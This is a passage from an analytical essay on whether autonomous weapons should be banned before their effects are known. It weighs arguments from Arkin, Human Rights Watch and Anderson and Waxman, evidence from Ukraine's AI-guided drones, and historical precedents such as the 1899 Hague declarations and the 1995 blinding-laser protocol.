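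- It does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure what it is looking at.
- It could carry better sensors than a soldier's eyes and ears, such as radar that sees through walls.
- It need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin says this is thought to have contributed to the shooting down of the Iranian airliner in 1988.
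- It could record and report crimes by the soldiers around it, and its presence might deter some of them.

The last point conflicts with the worry that a battlefield with fewer people would have fewer witnesses. A robot's recordings would help only if someone other than the army that owns the robot could see them.

Arkin's laboratory had tested a prototype only in simulation, and he wrote that robots would reach this standard "not soon and not easily". He would use them alongside soldiers, in wars between states, for narrow missions such as clearing rooms or countering snipers.

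Arkin (2015) called a ban premature but supported a moratorium on development and deployment until the goal of saving civilian lives could be achieved. So a prominent defender of autonomous weapons also concluded, as the five premises do, that they should not be permitted now. However, a halt to development could also stop the research he wants.

The benefits a ban might prevent depend on whether it covers use or development. A ban on using the weapons would still let engineers test software on recorded battles and learn how often it mistakes a civilian for a fighter. A ban on developing them, which Human Rights Watch also wants, would stop much of that work. The objection that a ban could sacrifice unknown benefits is therefore much stronger against a ban on development. But if states ban only use, companies and armies can keep investing in the weapons, which is one reason to expect that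 controlling them will get harder.

The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the Group of Governmental Experts, draws mostly on weapons and software that already existed. It lists five kinds of benefit: munitions that destroy or disarm themselves, software that makes commanders more aware of civilians, better estimates of a strike's effects, automated targeting, and machines that reduce the need to return fire immediately. One of its examples is from the Vietnam War, when American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it.

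Many of these examples are not autonomous weapons. People chose the bridge as a target, and people use the software that searches surveillance video. A few examples are closer to autonomous weapons. The CBU-105 bomb releases submunitions whose sensors find tanks, and a land-based version of the Phalanx shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, which gives soldiers time to consider their response. The paper offers good evidence that precision can spare civilians, but little evidence that taking the choice of target away from people spares them.

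The paper ends with its own argument from unforeseeability, which starts from premise 1 but reaches the opposite conclusion. People often find entirely new uses for technology, so the new technologies could give armies new ways to protect civilians. The United States concluded that governments should encourage such innovation rather than ban or stigmatise it.

### Would weapons under human control do as well?

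Human Rights Watch answered in its 2016 report that armies could get many of these benefits from other weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon, in which a person still decides whether to fire, can use comparable tracking technology, and its operator can sit far from the fighting. Simpler automatic systems can often handle missile defence. Human Rights Watch thinks the remaining advantages, such as operating without a radio link, do not justify the risks they bring.

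If that is right, Arkin makes the wrong comparison. He compares a robot with a frightened soldier, but a ban would still let armies give the soldier the same sensors as the robot, along with software that warns of nearby civilians. Arkin himself would welcome software that gives soldiers ethical advice.

Ukraine's drones allow a partial test. CSIS estimated in March 2025 that software that steers a drone through its final approach raises the hit rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. An increase from 20% to 70% would reduce the average number of drones needed for each hit from five to fewer than one and a half. Early tests reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat* also found that drones with automated pilots were far more likely to hit their targets.

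Ukraine made these drones much more accurate without giving up human control, since pilots still choose the targets for most of them. Human Rights Watch would expect this result.

The same software helps against jamming. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot describes a strike 20 kilometres away on what appeared to be a Russian tank. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," he said.

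The hit rates are weaker evidence about harm to civilians, because they measure how often a drone reaches the target its pilot picked, not how often the pilot picked correctly. If a pilot mistakes a family's car for a military one, a more reliable drone is more likely to hit the family. Fewer misses may mean fewer explosions in the wrong place, but CSIS cautions that the precision of these strikes is not very high.

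Human Rights Watch's answer is weakest when the pilot can't see the target. CSIS reports that the software can now recognise targets from about one kilometre away in combat, up from 300 metres, and from two kilometres in ideal conditions. If jamming cuts the video link five kilometres out, the pilot has no visible target to select. The army must then give up the attack or let the drone find a target.

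Breaking Defense reported that drones with AI guidance made up about 0.5% of Ukraine's drone purchases, or some 10,000. It also reported that Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report, thought the military wanted to raise that share to at least half in 2025, or about a million drones. At that scale, the need for a pilot to choose each target also becomes a serious limit.

Drones under human control therefore seem able to achieve most of the gain in accuracy, but not to attack on a very large scale or under the heaviest jamming. Being able to make such attacks is a military advantage, and it may be decisive for a country under invasion. None of these figures shows that a drone choosing its own targets would spare more civilians than a pilot using the same software.

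### No single moment of permission

The argument against permitting autonomous weapons "now" suggests that there is a decision to make. Anderson and Waxman doubt that there will be one, because they expect autonomy to arrive in small steps. They imagine a small armed robot that scouts ahead of soldiers in a town:

1. The robot looks for signs of enemy weapons and alerts a person, who decides whether to fire.
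2. The robot decides to fire, and the person can only veto the attack.
3. The robot fires by itself, but asks permission when it predicts civilian harm above a set level.

Armies might also cut the radio link to protect the robot from hacking. Each step looks small and has a practical justification. Even the second step may amount to full autonomy if the person has too little time or information to use the veto. Anderson and colleagues conclude that a ban would be easy to get around and hard to enforce, partly because reprogramming a weapon can remove the human role.

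This is a serious practical problem for a ban, but it also supports the fear behind premise 3. If there is no obvious point at which to refuse permission, an army could go from the first robot to the third without anyone deciding that machines should choose whom to kill. Anderson and Waxman themselves expect the change to erode the human role "slowly and indistinctly".

Governments can draw a line even where change is gradual. People don't change suddenly when they turn eighteen, but many countries let them vote only from that age. A line between robots that need a person's approval to fire and robots that don't would be just as artificial, and it could still be useful. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argued in 2024 that governments should decide where the line is before armies deploy weapons that cross it, since going back is much harder.

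Anderson and Waxman (2017), in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, still preferred case-by-case review to a categorical ban, with lawyers examining each change as engineers make it. The one real protection this offers against gradual drift is that the lawyers are supposed to compare each weapon with the law and not with the previous model, so a robot that can't tell civilians from fighters fails however small the latest change was.

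There is some evidence that such reviews can stop weapons. Human Rights Watch knew of no weapon that a state had stopped because of one, but Anderson and Waxman write that lawyers at the US Defense Department rejected blinding lasers in the 1990s and, reportedly, some cyber-weapons later. However, a review of one robot does not cover whether rivals will copy it or whether thousands of them would make a war harder to stop, so a series of lawful steps could still lead to the dangers in premise 2.

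### What a rival could do in the meantime

Anderson and Waxman expect a ban to have the least effect on the governments most likely to build the weapons. They also think unscrupulous governments have an easier engineering problem, writing that "Autonomous and unlawful is easy". It is fairly simple to make a robot that shoots at anyone firing a weapon, but not one that also takes account of the civilians nearby.

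An army facing the crude robot might need autonomous defences to react in time. In *Don't Ban Armed Robots in the U.S*, published in The New Republic, Anderson and Waxman warn that a ban covering research could leave law-abiding countries without those defences. If the rival's lead then became permanent, restraint would be the irreversible mistake, and premise 4 would count against the ban.

Some people who want strict limits accept part of this objection. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would ideally ban weapons that make lethal decisions without a person's direct involvement. But they imagine an aggressive power that refuses all limits and, over years or decades, develops autonomous weapons that nobody can counter with conventional forces, human-controlled autonomous weapons or nuclear deterrence. They concede that developing fully autonomous weapons as a deterrent "may pragmatically become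 a necessity" in that case.

The concession is narrow because it applies only if all three defences fail, a scenario that Simmons-Edler and colleagues call far from guaranteed. They also concede only that a country might need the weapons at that point. The concession supports permitting the weapons now only if a country that waited could not catch up.

Whether a state that held back could catch up with a rival depends on which parts of the weapons are hard to copy. The computers are easy to obtain. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of the V-Bat, an American drone that can fly in autonomous swarms. Its maker listed a processor that performs 100 trillion operations per second, far below the 4,800 trillion limit that was in US export rules. The software and the engineers are also widely available. If autonomous weapons spread as easily as opponents of permission fear, a rival's lead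 should be short.

Data may be a bigger obstacle. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect the quality of military datasets to limit how well the weapons work, and a country that has not fought a recent war may have little footage to train its software on. Factories and training also take time. A country at peace might accept a two-year delay, but Ukraine could not. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reports that Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, warned that the country has less than two years to master such drones.

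Uncertainty also makes the rivalry worse. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, argue that governments that don't know how effective the weapons will be may overestimate them, because investing too little seems more dangerous than investing too much. Rivals see the spending and increase their own, and these precautions together produce the arms race that both sides wanted to avoid.

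A treaty that took effect only after the main producers had joined would ease this fear, but it would do little about a government that signed and then cheated. Such a government's neighbours have good reason to want autonomous defences ready.

### Is the uncertainty equal on both sides?

Many supporters of a ban predict that machines will never be able to follow international humanitarian law. Anderson and Waxman reply that this is also a forecast, and that "No basis exists" for such sweeping conclusions about technology. They accept that the machines may never be good enough, but object to ruling out success in advance.

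Human Rights Watch comes close to agreeing with this objection. It considers success highly unlikely but admits that future capabilities are uncertain. Its precautionary argument relies on "an equal lack of proof" on both sides, which supports neither side if it is in fact equal.

Anderson and Waxman make confident forecasts too, calling the steady automation of warfare "frankly inevitable". They could defend this forecast by arguing that the general direction of a technology is easier to predict than whether it will achieve a particular skill. That claim fits the record of past forecasts, but supporters of a ban can use the same defence when they predict that the weapons will spread.

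The relevance of a forecast also depends on the weapon. Anderson and Waxman expect responsible armies to give early autonomous weapons simple rules, such as not firing if a person is within a certain distance of the target. Such a weapon would not need humanlike judgement about proportionality, so even if machines never have that judgement, that would be no reason to ban it.

Even when we don't know how likely a good outcome is, we can work out how likely it would have to be to justify permission. Suppose permission brings a gain *G* if the weapons turn out well and a loss *L* if they turn out badly. Permission is worthwhile only if the probability of a good outcome is above *L* ÷ (*L* + *G*). This threshold is 0.5 if the gain and loss are equal, and 0.9 if the loss is nine times the gain. So even when the odds are uncertain, there can be a strong case for either side, depending on how large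 the loss is relative to the gain.

#### The size of the worst case

The humanitarian gain from better weapons is limited, because even a perfect autonomous weapon could save only the civilians whom other weapons would have killed. A new method of mass attack could kill many more people than that. This is a good reason to treat wrongly banning autonomous weapons differently from wrongly permitting them.

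Comparing the possible harm from permitting autonomous weapons with the civilian lives they might save doesn't settle the matter, because permitting them could have other benefits. If a ban helped an aggressor conquer its neighbour, the loss could also be far larger than the present number of civilian deaths. The possible harm most clearly exceeds the possible benefit for weapons that would help an attacker kill many people but do little for a defender, and least clearly for weapons that shoot down incoming drones.

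#### Which mistake is easier to undo

Governments can lift an unnecessary ban more easily than they can recall weapons that others have copied. This difference matters even to someone who isn't especially afraid of bad outcomes, as the option-value example showed.

Anderson and Waxman would reply that nobody will ask to lift a ban if nobody knows what benefits it is preventing. But their own predictions make such ignorance unlikely. They expect people to grow used to driverless cars and robotic surgery, and then to demand equally reliable machines in war. People would therefore still see from civilian technology what autonomous weapons might achieve, even under a complete ban.

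Lifting the ban could still be politically difficult, because campaigners want the weapons to carry a stigma, and a stigma does not disappear when new test results arrive. Any deaths in the meantime because armies used worse weapons would also be irreversible. On balance, a mistaken ban looks easier to correct than a mistaken permission, especially if the ban has a date for review.

#### Who would suffer from the mistake

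Autonomous weapons protect the soldiers of the army that uses them. If the weapons fail, many of the victims will be civilians who had no say in the decision. People usually need a better justification for putting others at risk than for taking a risk themselves.

But a ban also puts other people at risk. Some opponents of autonomous weapons fear that wars with fewer casualties would be easier to start. Anderson and Waxman answer that withholding safer weapons for this reason would treat soldiers and civilians as hostages, keeping them in danger to deter their leaders from going to war. They have a point, but only if the weapons are safer, and the people who would die in the additional wars deserve protection too.

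Considering who would suffer supports asking for much stronger evidence before a weapon operates in a city than before it defends a ship in the open ocean, but it doesn't show that a ban is right.

### Why some campaigners turned to objections of principle

In diplomacy, opponents of a ban have often benefited from the claim that nobody knows what will happen. An article on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva describes how they used it to call for more research and data before any decision. It also argues that campaigners for a ban made this easier by saying that the weapons did not yet exist, which suggested that there was no hurry.

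According to the article, campaigners gradually put less weight on what the weapons would do and more on the principle that machines should not decide whom to kill. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2018 that organisations and experts had called for a ban "particularly on moral grounds". Its earlier reports had also included moral objections, so the change was one of emphasis.

The principle has public support. Human Rights Watch cites a 2015 survey of 1,002 people from 54 countries in which 56% opposed the weapons. The most common reason, given by 34% of all respondents, was that people should always make decisions about life and death.

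Someone can hold this view and still be optimistic about the technology. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is stronger than critics have admitted. He still considers the weapons unethical, because the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters does not rest only on consequences.

Anderson and Waxman respond that the morality of using a weapon depends on how reliably it behaves, not on whether a person or a machine controls it. They admit that the disagreement is hard to resolve, because people either accept the principle or they don't. This helps campaigners, because no test result can refute them and their opponents can no longer answer "we don't know yet".

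The change creates problems for the argument from uncertainty. If killing by machine is always wrong, forecasts about the technology are irrelevant, and the five premises add little. The principle is also narrower. It applies to weapons that kill people, but it hardly applies when two sets of machines destroy each other's ships and aircraft and so draw their governments into a war. Concern about unpredictable escalation covers that case.

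Basing a ban on this principle also rules out support from possible allies such as Arkin, who could support a moratorium because it left open whether robots would save civilian lives. The principle holds that using them would be wrong even if they did.

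## Past attempts to ban weapons before they were used

Campaigners against autonomous weapons often cite the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which has held. Critics can cite the 1899 ban on dropping bombs from balloons, which governments abandoned once aircraft became useful. Both bans came early, but governments knew much more about blinding lasers in 1995 than about aerial bombing in 1899. An argument based on what nobody can foresee depends on whether an early ban can work when governments know very little about the weapon.

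### Explosive bullets, 1868

In 1863 the Russian army developed a bullet that exploded when it hit something hard, for use against ammunition wagons. By 1867 it had a version that also exploded on hitting a person. An ordinary bullet was usually enough to put a soldier out of action, so the explosion mainly made the wound worse. Russia called a conference, and in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 nineteen states, nearly all of them European, gave up explosive or inflammable projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. The promise applied only to wars among these states. Britain had insisted on this condition, which left it free to use the bullets in colonial wars.

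The delegates had to guess little, because the bullet already existed and its effect on a body was clear. They mainly forecast that armies would adopt it unless all of them agreed not to.

Even so, the wording of the 400-gram rule became outdated. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that armies now regularly use tracer rounds, small grenades and exploding bullets meant for equipment, all of which break the rule. But armies have not commonly used bullets designed to explode inside a person, which the rule was meant to prevent.

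In the 1890s Britain began making a bullet at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, that widened inside the body without exploding. The British government argued that the 1868 ban on exploding bullets did not cover it. This was literally true, but the wounds were similar, and at the Hague peace conference of 1899 other states used the comparison to win a ban on bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body". They may also have been glad to take a useful weapon away from Britain, which accepted the ban in 1907. Britain already had the bullets when the 1899 ban was adopted, but the early ban of 1868 had made the new one easier to argue for.

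The ban on expanding bullets also suggests that governments may not easily lift a ban that turns out to be unnecessary. Many police forces prefer these bullets because they stop an attacker sooner and are less likely to pass through the body and hit a bystander. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that the extra injury has a purpose and so is not "unnecessary". Yet most armies still obey the ban more than a century later. A ban on autonomous weapons might likewise stay in place, even if some people supported it because states could always lift it.

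### Balloons, 1899

The Hague conference also considered balloons. An army could drop explosives from a balloon but could hardly steer it or aim the explosives. Delegates expected that steerable balloons would soon make accurate attacks possible, so they banned launching projectiles and explosives from balloons, or by similar new methods, for only five years. Britain refused to join.

The 1899 Hague declaration against dropping explosives from balloons was effectively a moratorium, which makes it the closest precedent for not permitting autonomous weapons now. Its drafters also sensibly allowed for technology they could not foresee by including similar new methods, which covered aeroplanes four years before the Wright brothers flew one.

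The ban expired, and states drew up a renewal in 1907. Watts (2015) reports in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* that France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify it. France and Germany had made progress with aircraft and expected to benefit from them. Britain had changed its position and now supported the ban because it feared that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy. The renewal is technically still in force, but it did not stop aerial bombing. An Italian pilot bombed targets in Libya from an aeroplane in 1911, and a German airship bombed Liège in August 1914, killing nine civilians.

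The balloon ban failed because some governments learned that the weapon might be useful to them, not because its drafters couldn't describe an unknown weapon. The case for waiting depends on governments using what they learn to make a better decision. By 1907 they had learned that aircraft were promising, but not what aircraft would do to cities. Even in the Second World War, air forces lacked the accuracy that delegates had hoped for in 1899, and although they could burn down a city, they often could not hit a particular factory.

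A moratorium on autonomous weapons could end at a similarly bad time, after armies have seen how well the weapons work despite jamming but before anyone has used them in a mass attack on civilians.

### Gas shells, 1899

A third declaration at The Hague banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases, before any army had a working shell of this kind. The American delegate Alfred Thayer Mahan, a naval officer and historian, opposed the ban because nobody had tested such shells, so nobody could show that they would be needlessly cruel. He added that people had always called new weapons barbarous but had eventually adopted them. The United States did not sign the declaration.

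Mahan's objection was tested in the First World War. In 2013, Anderson and Waxman made the same objection to banning autonomous weapons.

Scharre and Lamberth describe how the ban broke down. In October 1914 Germany fired 3,000 shells of a chemical irritant at British troops, with no effect. In January 1915 it fired 18,000 tear-gas shells at Russian positions, but the cold stopped the gas from spreading. On 22 April 1915, German soldiers near Ypres opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine into the French lines. Germany said this was legal because the declaration banned only projectiles. Britain released gas from canisters a few months later, and soon both sides were firing gas shells and no longer pretending to follow the rule.

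The delegates who wanted the ban correctly predicted that gas would be horrible, but Mahan was also right that nobody knew how useful it would be. Scharre and Lamberth think this ignorance is part of why the ban failed. By the spring of 1915 both sides were desperate to break the stalemate, and gas might have done it. By 1939 the major powers knew that gas had killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, less than 1% of the war's dead, and had mostly provoked retaliation in kind. They all held large stocks during the Second World War but hardly used them on the battlefield.

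A better treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, was also in place by then. But a treaty had already existed in 1914, and Scharre and Lamberth give more weight to what armies had learned.

This is a problem for premise 4, which holds that weapons become harder to control later. Gas became easier to control after armies had used it, but only because it turned out to be a poor weapon, and tens of thousands of people died before armies learned this. Experience with aircraft made them harder to control. Waiting will make a ban on autonomous weapons harder if they prove decisive in battle and may make one easier if they disappoint, but nobody can know in advance which will happen.

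#### Wording that outlasted its authors

The canisters at Ypres suggest that people will look for ways around a precise early rule. Canfil (2026), in *Convergent Flexibility*, tested whether general wording works better. He asked 450 legal professionals to write advice on whether a treaty covered a hypothetical new technology. Some read a treaty that named specific things, and others read a more general one. Some advised a government that wanted to use the technology, while others gave an impartial view.

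Readers of the specific treaty usually argued that the new technology was permitted and that only an amendment could restrict it. Readers of the general treaty were more likely to say that the technology was already prohibited, even when their client wanted the opposite answer. Those advising a government often warned that a convenient reading would damage the government's credibility.

Canfil also cites the Geneva Protocol, which bans poisonous "or other gases" and similar materials in fewer than 350 words. In 1965 news broke that American and South Vietnamese forces were using new, stronger kinds of tear gas in combat. The United States had not ratified the protocol and argued that tear gas was humane, but most of its allies would not openly support that position. In 1975 President Ford renounced most uses of the gas in war, and the United States joined the treaty.

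He contrasts this with the much longer Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which did not list the Russian nerve agents known as novichok. This half of the comparison is weaker than he suggests, because the convention defines a chemical weapon as any toxic chemical intended for a prohibited purpose, listed or not. Poisoning someone with novichok was therefore already a violation. The omission mainly affected what states had to declare and open to inspectors.

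General wording can therefore extend a ban to inventions its drafters never imagined. But such a ban restrains governments that want to appear law-abiding, and it would not have stopped Germany in 1915.

### New weapons of mass destruction, 1975

In 1975 the Soviet Union asked the UN General Assembly to support a treaty against developing or making any new type of weapon of mass destruction. The draft did not name the weapons, which states would specify in later negotiations.

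Western governments replied that nobody could define a weapon that did not exist, or check that another country was not developing it. They preferred to negotiate over each new weapon once someone could identify it. The Soviet Union later gave examples of such weapons, including beams of charged particles and very low-frequency sound, but no general treaty followed.

The worry about checking compliance was well founded. Scharre and Lamberth report that the Soviet Union was secretly building a new biological weapons programme while it was joining the 1972 convention against such weapons. A treaty against weapons nobody had identified would have been even easier to break in secret.

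States can sometimes define an unknown weapon by its effects, so the claim that nobody can define one was too strong. In 1977 states agreed to ban the hostile use of techniques that modify the environment with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". Apart from American cloud-seeding during the Vietnam War, such techniques were mostly hypothetical. Because the drafters defined the weapon by its effects, they did not need to know whether an army would one day trigger earthquakes or redirect storms. Scharre and Lamberth count this ban as a success, although there is little sign that any army had a practical weapon to give up.

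Defining a weapon by its effects works less well for autonomous weapons, because a drone's explosive does the same damage whether a pilot or software chose the target. The worst dangers, such as a swarm killing thousands of people, have distinctive effects, but a ban limited to those would permit most autonomous weapons.

### Blinding lasers, 1995

By the 1980s, armies used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and engineers could see that a laser might also permanently blind soldiers. Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on blinding lasers at an international Red Cross conference in 1986. Most governments ignored the proposal or thought such weapons were science fiction.

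The ICRC then held expert meetings on blinding lasers. *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic, collects the forecasts from these meetings and the negotiations that followed. The ICRC said that blinding lasers would cost no more than ordinary rifles and that companies were about to make and export them on a large scale. Experts expected criminals, terrorists and repressive governments to get them. In 1991 they estimated that rich countries would keep their lead for 20 to 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch thinks this helped persuade armies that they would be better off if nobody had the weapons.

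In early 1995 two models of laser weapon suitable for use against people appeared on the market. The United States dropped its opposition to a ban and cancelled its research programme. That October the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted a protocol banning lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye. It does not cover lasers that blind someone by accident, or "dazzlers", which blind people only temporarily. According to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, 110 states had joined the protocol by July 2024.

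In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, Crootof (2015) called the prohibition by far the most successful ban on a new type of weapon. She wrote that no member had broken it and that no state had ever used the lasers in armed conflict.

Blinding lasers were new, but governments could read a sales brochure for one and knew what it would do to an eye. They were less certain about the future of medicine. An article on the legal site Just Security argues that supporters of the ban assumed blindness would remain incurable, and that progress in treating it is undermining that assumption. The example suggests that an early ban can rest on an unreliable forecast even when the people who draft it understand the weapon well.

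#### The right moment

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2019), a blog post that does not state the organisation's official position, notes that governments did little about lasers while the weapons seemed far off and acted when they were about to arrive. It argues that an early ban has its best chance in this short period, when the threat is real enough to alarm governments but armies do not yet depend on the weapon, and presents this as a way to address the Collingridge dilemma.

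The advice is sensible but hard to follow for autonomous weapons. Forecasts of their arrival have been unreliable, and outsiders may not notice when they arrive. Advertisements for the Kargu-2's machine learning did not have the effect that advertisements for laser weapons had in 1995. If the reports from Ukraine are right, the best time for a ban has probably passed for small attack drones. It may still be ahead for large swarms.

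### Can a failed ban still help?

Judging each ban by whether armies obeyed it at first may be too strict. An early rule can bring a weapon into legal debate, give later negotiators wording to build on and force governments to justify themselves. On this view, even the failed bans of 1899 were worth having.

The history of bombing gives this idea some support. In 1907, states that could not agree to ban bombing from the air still agreed not to bombard undefended towns "by whatever means". Lawyers drafted fuller rules for air warfare in 1923. No state formally adopted them, but the League of Nations cited them when it condemned the bombing of Spain and China in the 1930s, and a Tokyo court treated them as customary law in 1963. In 1977, states finally agreed on detailed treaty rules to protect civilians from bombing, in Additional Protocol I.

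The ban on gas also grew stronger after it failed. The 1925 treaty banned the use of gas in war, and the 1993 convention banned making or owning chemical weapons. According to an article from the Hoover Institution, the modern ban is strong partly because inspectors enforce it.

A later success does not prove that an earlier failed ban contributed to it. After two world wars, states would have had strong reasons to protect civilians from bombing even without the 1899 balloon ban. The claim that failed bans help later ones is also hard to refute, because a supporter can say of any failed rule that its benefits are still to come. It is most convincing for expanding bullets, where negotiators explicitly relied on the 1868 rule and succeeded within about 30 years.

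This precedent offers only limited comfort to people who worry that autonomous weapons will soon be beyond control. The detailed rules on bombing came 78 years after the balloon ban, by which time air raids had killed hundreds of thousands of civilians. Still, the precedent is a reason not to treat a weak or late treaty as worthless. The definitions and standards of human control that diplomats have discussed in Geneva could be useful after a disaster even if they don't prevent one.

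### Why some bans hold

Scharre and Lamberth explain the record by whether states want a ban and whether it can work. Whether states want one depends on how horrible the weapon seems compared with how useful it is. A ban is more likely to work when the rule is clear, armies are able to obey it, states can see whether others are obeying, and few countries need to agree.

Scharre and Lamberth think a weapon's newness can make it both easier and harder to ban. States find it easier to give up a weapon that their armed forces do not depend on and that no part of the military is defending. However, states also don't know how useful or how horrible a new weapon will be, and may refuse to give up something that could win a war. Scharre and Lamberth advise focusing early bans on what a weapon is intended to do, as the laser protocol does, because technical details are likely to change.

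Watts reaches a similar view from six criteria: how effective a weapon is, how new it is, how widely armies have deployed it, whether doctors can treat the wounds, how much it disrupts the balance of power, and how notorious it is. He considers effectiveness probably the most important. He finds a mixed record on newness. States accepted early limits on bombing, gas and biological weapons, but resisted them for submarines, nuclear weapons and, for years, lasers.

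In Watts's account, deployment has a clearer effect. States have long resisted bans on weapons they have deployed, but have been somewhat willing to limit those they have not. Still, he calls deployed weapons "by no means prohibition proof", citing landmines and cluster munitions. States also accept limits on the use of deployed weapons more readily than bans, he says. He warns against reading too much into the pattern, however. Armies are unlikely to deploy an obviously unlawful weapon, so some undeployed weapons may be easy to ban because nobody wanted them.

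Crootof combines her own criteria for a successful weapons ban with those of Watts into a list of twelve. By these criteria, a ban is more likely to succeed if armed forces have not yet adopted the weapon, but also if the weapon is not novel and people understand its effects well. Armed forces have not adopted an unknown weapon, but it is novel and people do not understand its effects. Explosive bullets and blinding lasers came close to meeting all these conditions, because they were familiar enough to understand and not yet in wide use.

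#### Bans compared with partial limits

Scharre and Lamberth also found that complete bans on a weapon have usually worked better than rules that allow it only in some circumstances. Limited permission for autonomous weapons would be a rule of the second kind.

Russia proposed banning submarines at the Hague conference in 1899, but many delegates thought they would only be useful for defending coasts, and the conference rejected the idea. States instead expected submarines to follow the ordinary rules of naval war, which required a captain to give a warning and make sure the crew was safe before sinking a merchant ship. But a submarine on the surface was easy to ram or shoot, and it had no room for another ship's crew. Britain armed its merchant ships, and in 1917 Germany abandoned the limits altogether. States repeated the rules in treaties in 1930 and 1936. Hitler ordered the German navy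 to follow them on the day Britain declared war in 1939, but began to relax them within weeks.

This is better evidence for premise 3 than the history of cluster munitions, because here written limits existed and failed. Scharre and Lamberth write that limits on where armies may use landmines and incendiary weapons have also worked poorly.

However, this comparison is somewhat unfair to partial limits, because states tend to choose them for weapons they value too much to give up, and are later tempted to break them for the same reason. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that complete bans on military aircraft and submarines might have succeeded. This is hard to believe for aircraft, since several great powers would not even renew a ban on dropping bombs from them.

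The submarine rules were also flawed because a submarine could not follow them without giving up its main advantage. Some limits on autonomous weapons would be much easier to obey. A warship's gun loses little if its software lets it fire only at fast incoming objects. A rule that kept attack drones out of cities would be more like the submarine rules, because an army fighting in a city would have a strong reason to break it.

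### How far autonomous weapons resemble lasers

Human Rights Watch offers the 1995 ban on blinding lasers as a model for banning fully autonomous weapons. It finds the same concerns in both debates, including harm to civilians, the spread of the weapons to people who ignore the law, and conflict with the public conscience. It also argues that a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not hold back useful technology such as driverless cars, just as armies kept their other lasers after 1995.

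Crootof replies that the two weapons differ in most of the ways that decide whether a ban succeeds. She lists twelve criteria and thinks only one, public campaigning, favours a ban on autonomous weapons. She considers the others unfavourable, unclear or irrelevant. The table compares the weapons on some of the main points, with the entries for autonomous weapons updated.

| | Blinding lasers in 1995 | Autonomous weapons in 2026 |
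|---|---|---|
| What a ban covers | One intended effect, permanent blindness | A function that engineers can add to many weapons |
| Military value | Modest, since dazzlers can do a similar job | High against fast missiles and under radio jamming |
| Injury | Unusual and permanent | The same as from other bombs and bullets |
| Use so far | None in war | Decades in air defence, and a few reported attacks by AI-guided drones |
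| Signs of a violation | Distinctive eye injuries | Often none that outsiders can see |
| Public campaign | Strong | Strong |

Human Rights Watch accepts that autonomous weapons could revolutionise war and that blinding lasers would not have, so it considers a ban on autonomous weapons more urgent. Crootof objects that this ignores how the difference affects governments' willingness to give the weapons up. Both points can be true, because a greater potential to change war makes a weapon more dangerous and armies less likely to renounce it.

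The comparison with lasers would be stronger if states banned only autonomous weapons that search for and attack people. They could then keep their anti-missile guns, just as they kept their dazzlers, and the rule would be clearer. But Ukraine would still lose a possible way to counter jamming, and software would still be hard to inspect. Scharre and Lamberth mention that banning all small armed drones, autonomous or not, would avoid the need to inspect software. That ban would be much easier to check, but today armies would have to give up a weapon they use constantly.

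Crootof expects states to regulate some weapons they refuse to ban. She favors a general treaty on autonomous weapons, with separate protocols on subjects such as accountability and the spread of the weapons.

### What a handful of cases can prove

There have been very few attempts at early bans, and the success rate depends on which ones we count. If we count explosive bullets, environmental modification and blinding lasers as successes, and balloons, gas shells and the 1975 proposal as failures, three of six attempts succeeded. If these were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 12% to 88%, which is too wide to be much use.

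These cases are not a random sample, because historians remember attempts that reached a conference and not the ideas that officials dropped beforehand. In most of the successful cases, governments knew what they were giving up or did not much want it. Only the gas shells, the environmental techniques and the weapons in the Soviet proposal were largely unknown when governments discussed them. The ban on gas shells collapsed, the ban on environmental techniques has held but covers weapons that armies may never have been able to build, and the Soviet proposal never became a treaty.

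Lists of criteria do not solve the problem of having so few cases. With twelve criteria and six cases, it is easy to find some combination that separates successful bans from failed ones, even if most of the criteria make no difference. Crootof and Watts reduce this risk by also studying weapons that armies had already used, but those cases provide less evidence about bans on weapons that have not yet been used.

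It is also hard to tell whether a ban is why armies did without a weapon. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided an arms race in neutron bombs, which kill people but leave most buildings standing, even though no treaty required them to. Armies might have given up blinding lasers without a ban too, since they had other ways to do the same job. Or the ban may have kept the lasers from becoming the cheap, widespread weapon that the ICRC predicted, a forecast that was never tested because the ban held.

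## How to write a rule for technology nobody can foresee

A treaty against autonomous weapons has to describe them, and its drafters know only the weapons of their own time. In 2015 they might reasonably have banned robots that use a camera to recognise people. That rule would not cover a drone that finds soldiers by their phone signals. A ban on every weapon that selects its own targets would also have included the anti-missile guns that navies have relied on since about 1980.

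A longer list of machines would also go out of date. Drafters can instead describe a weapon by what it does or what it is for, set requirements for the people who use it, or leave part of the decision to a later meeting.

### One definition and three weapons

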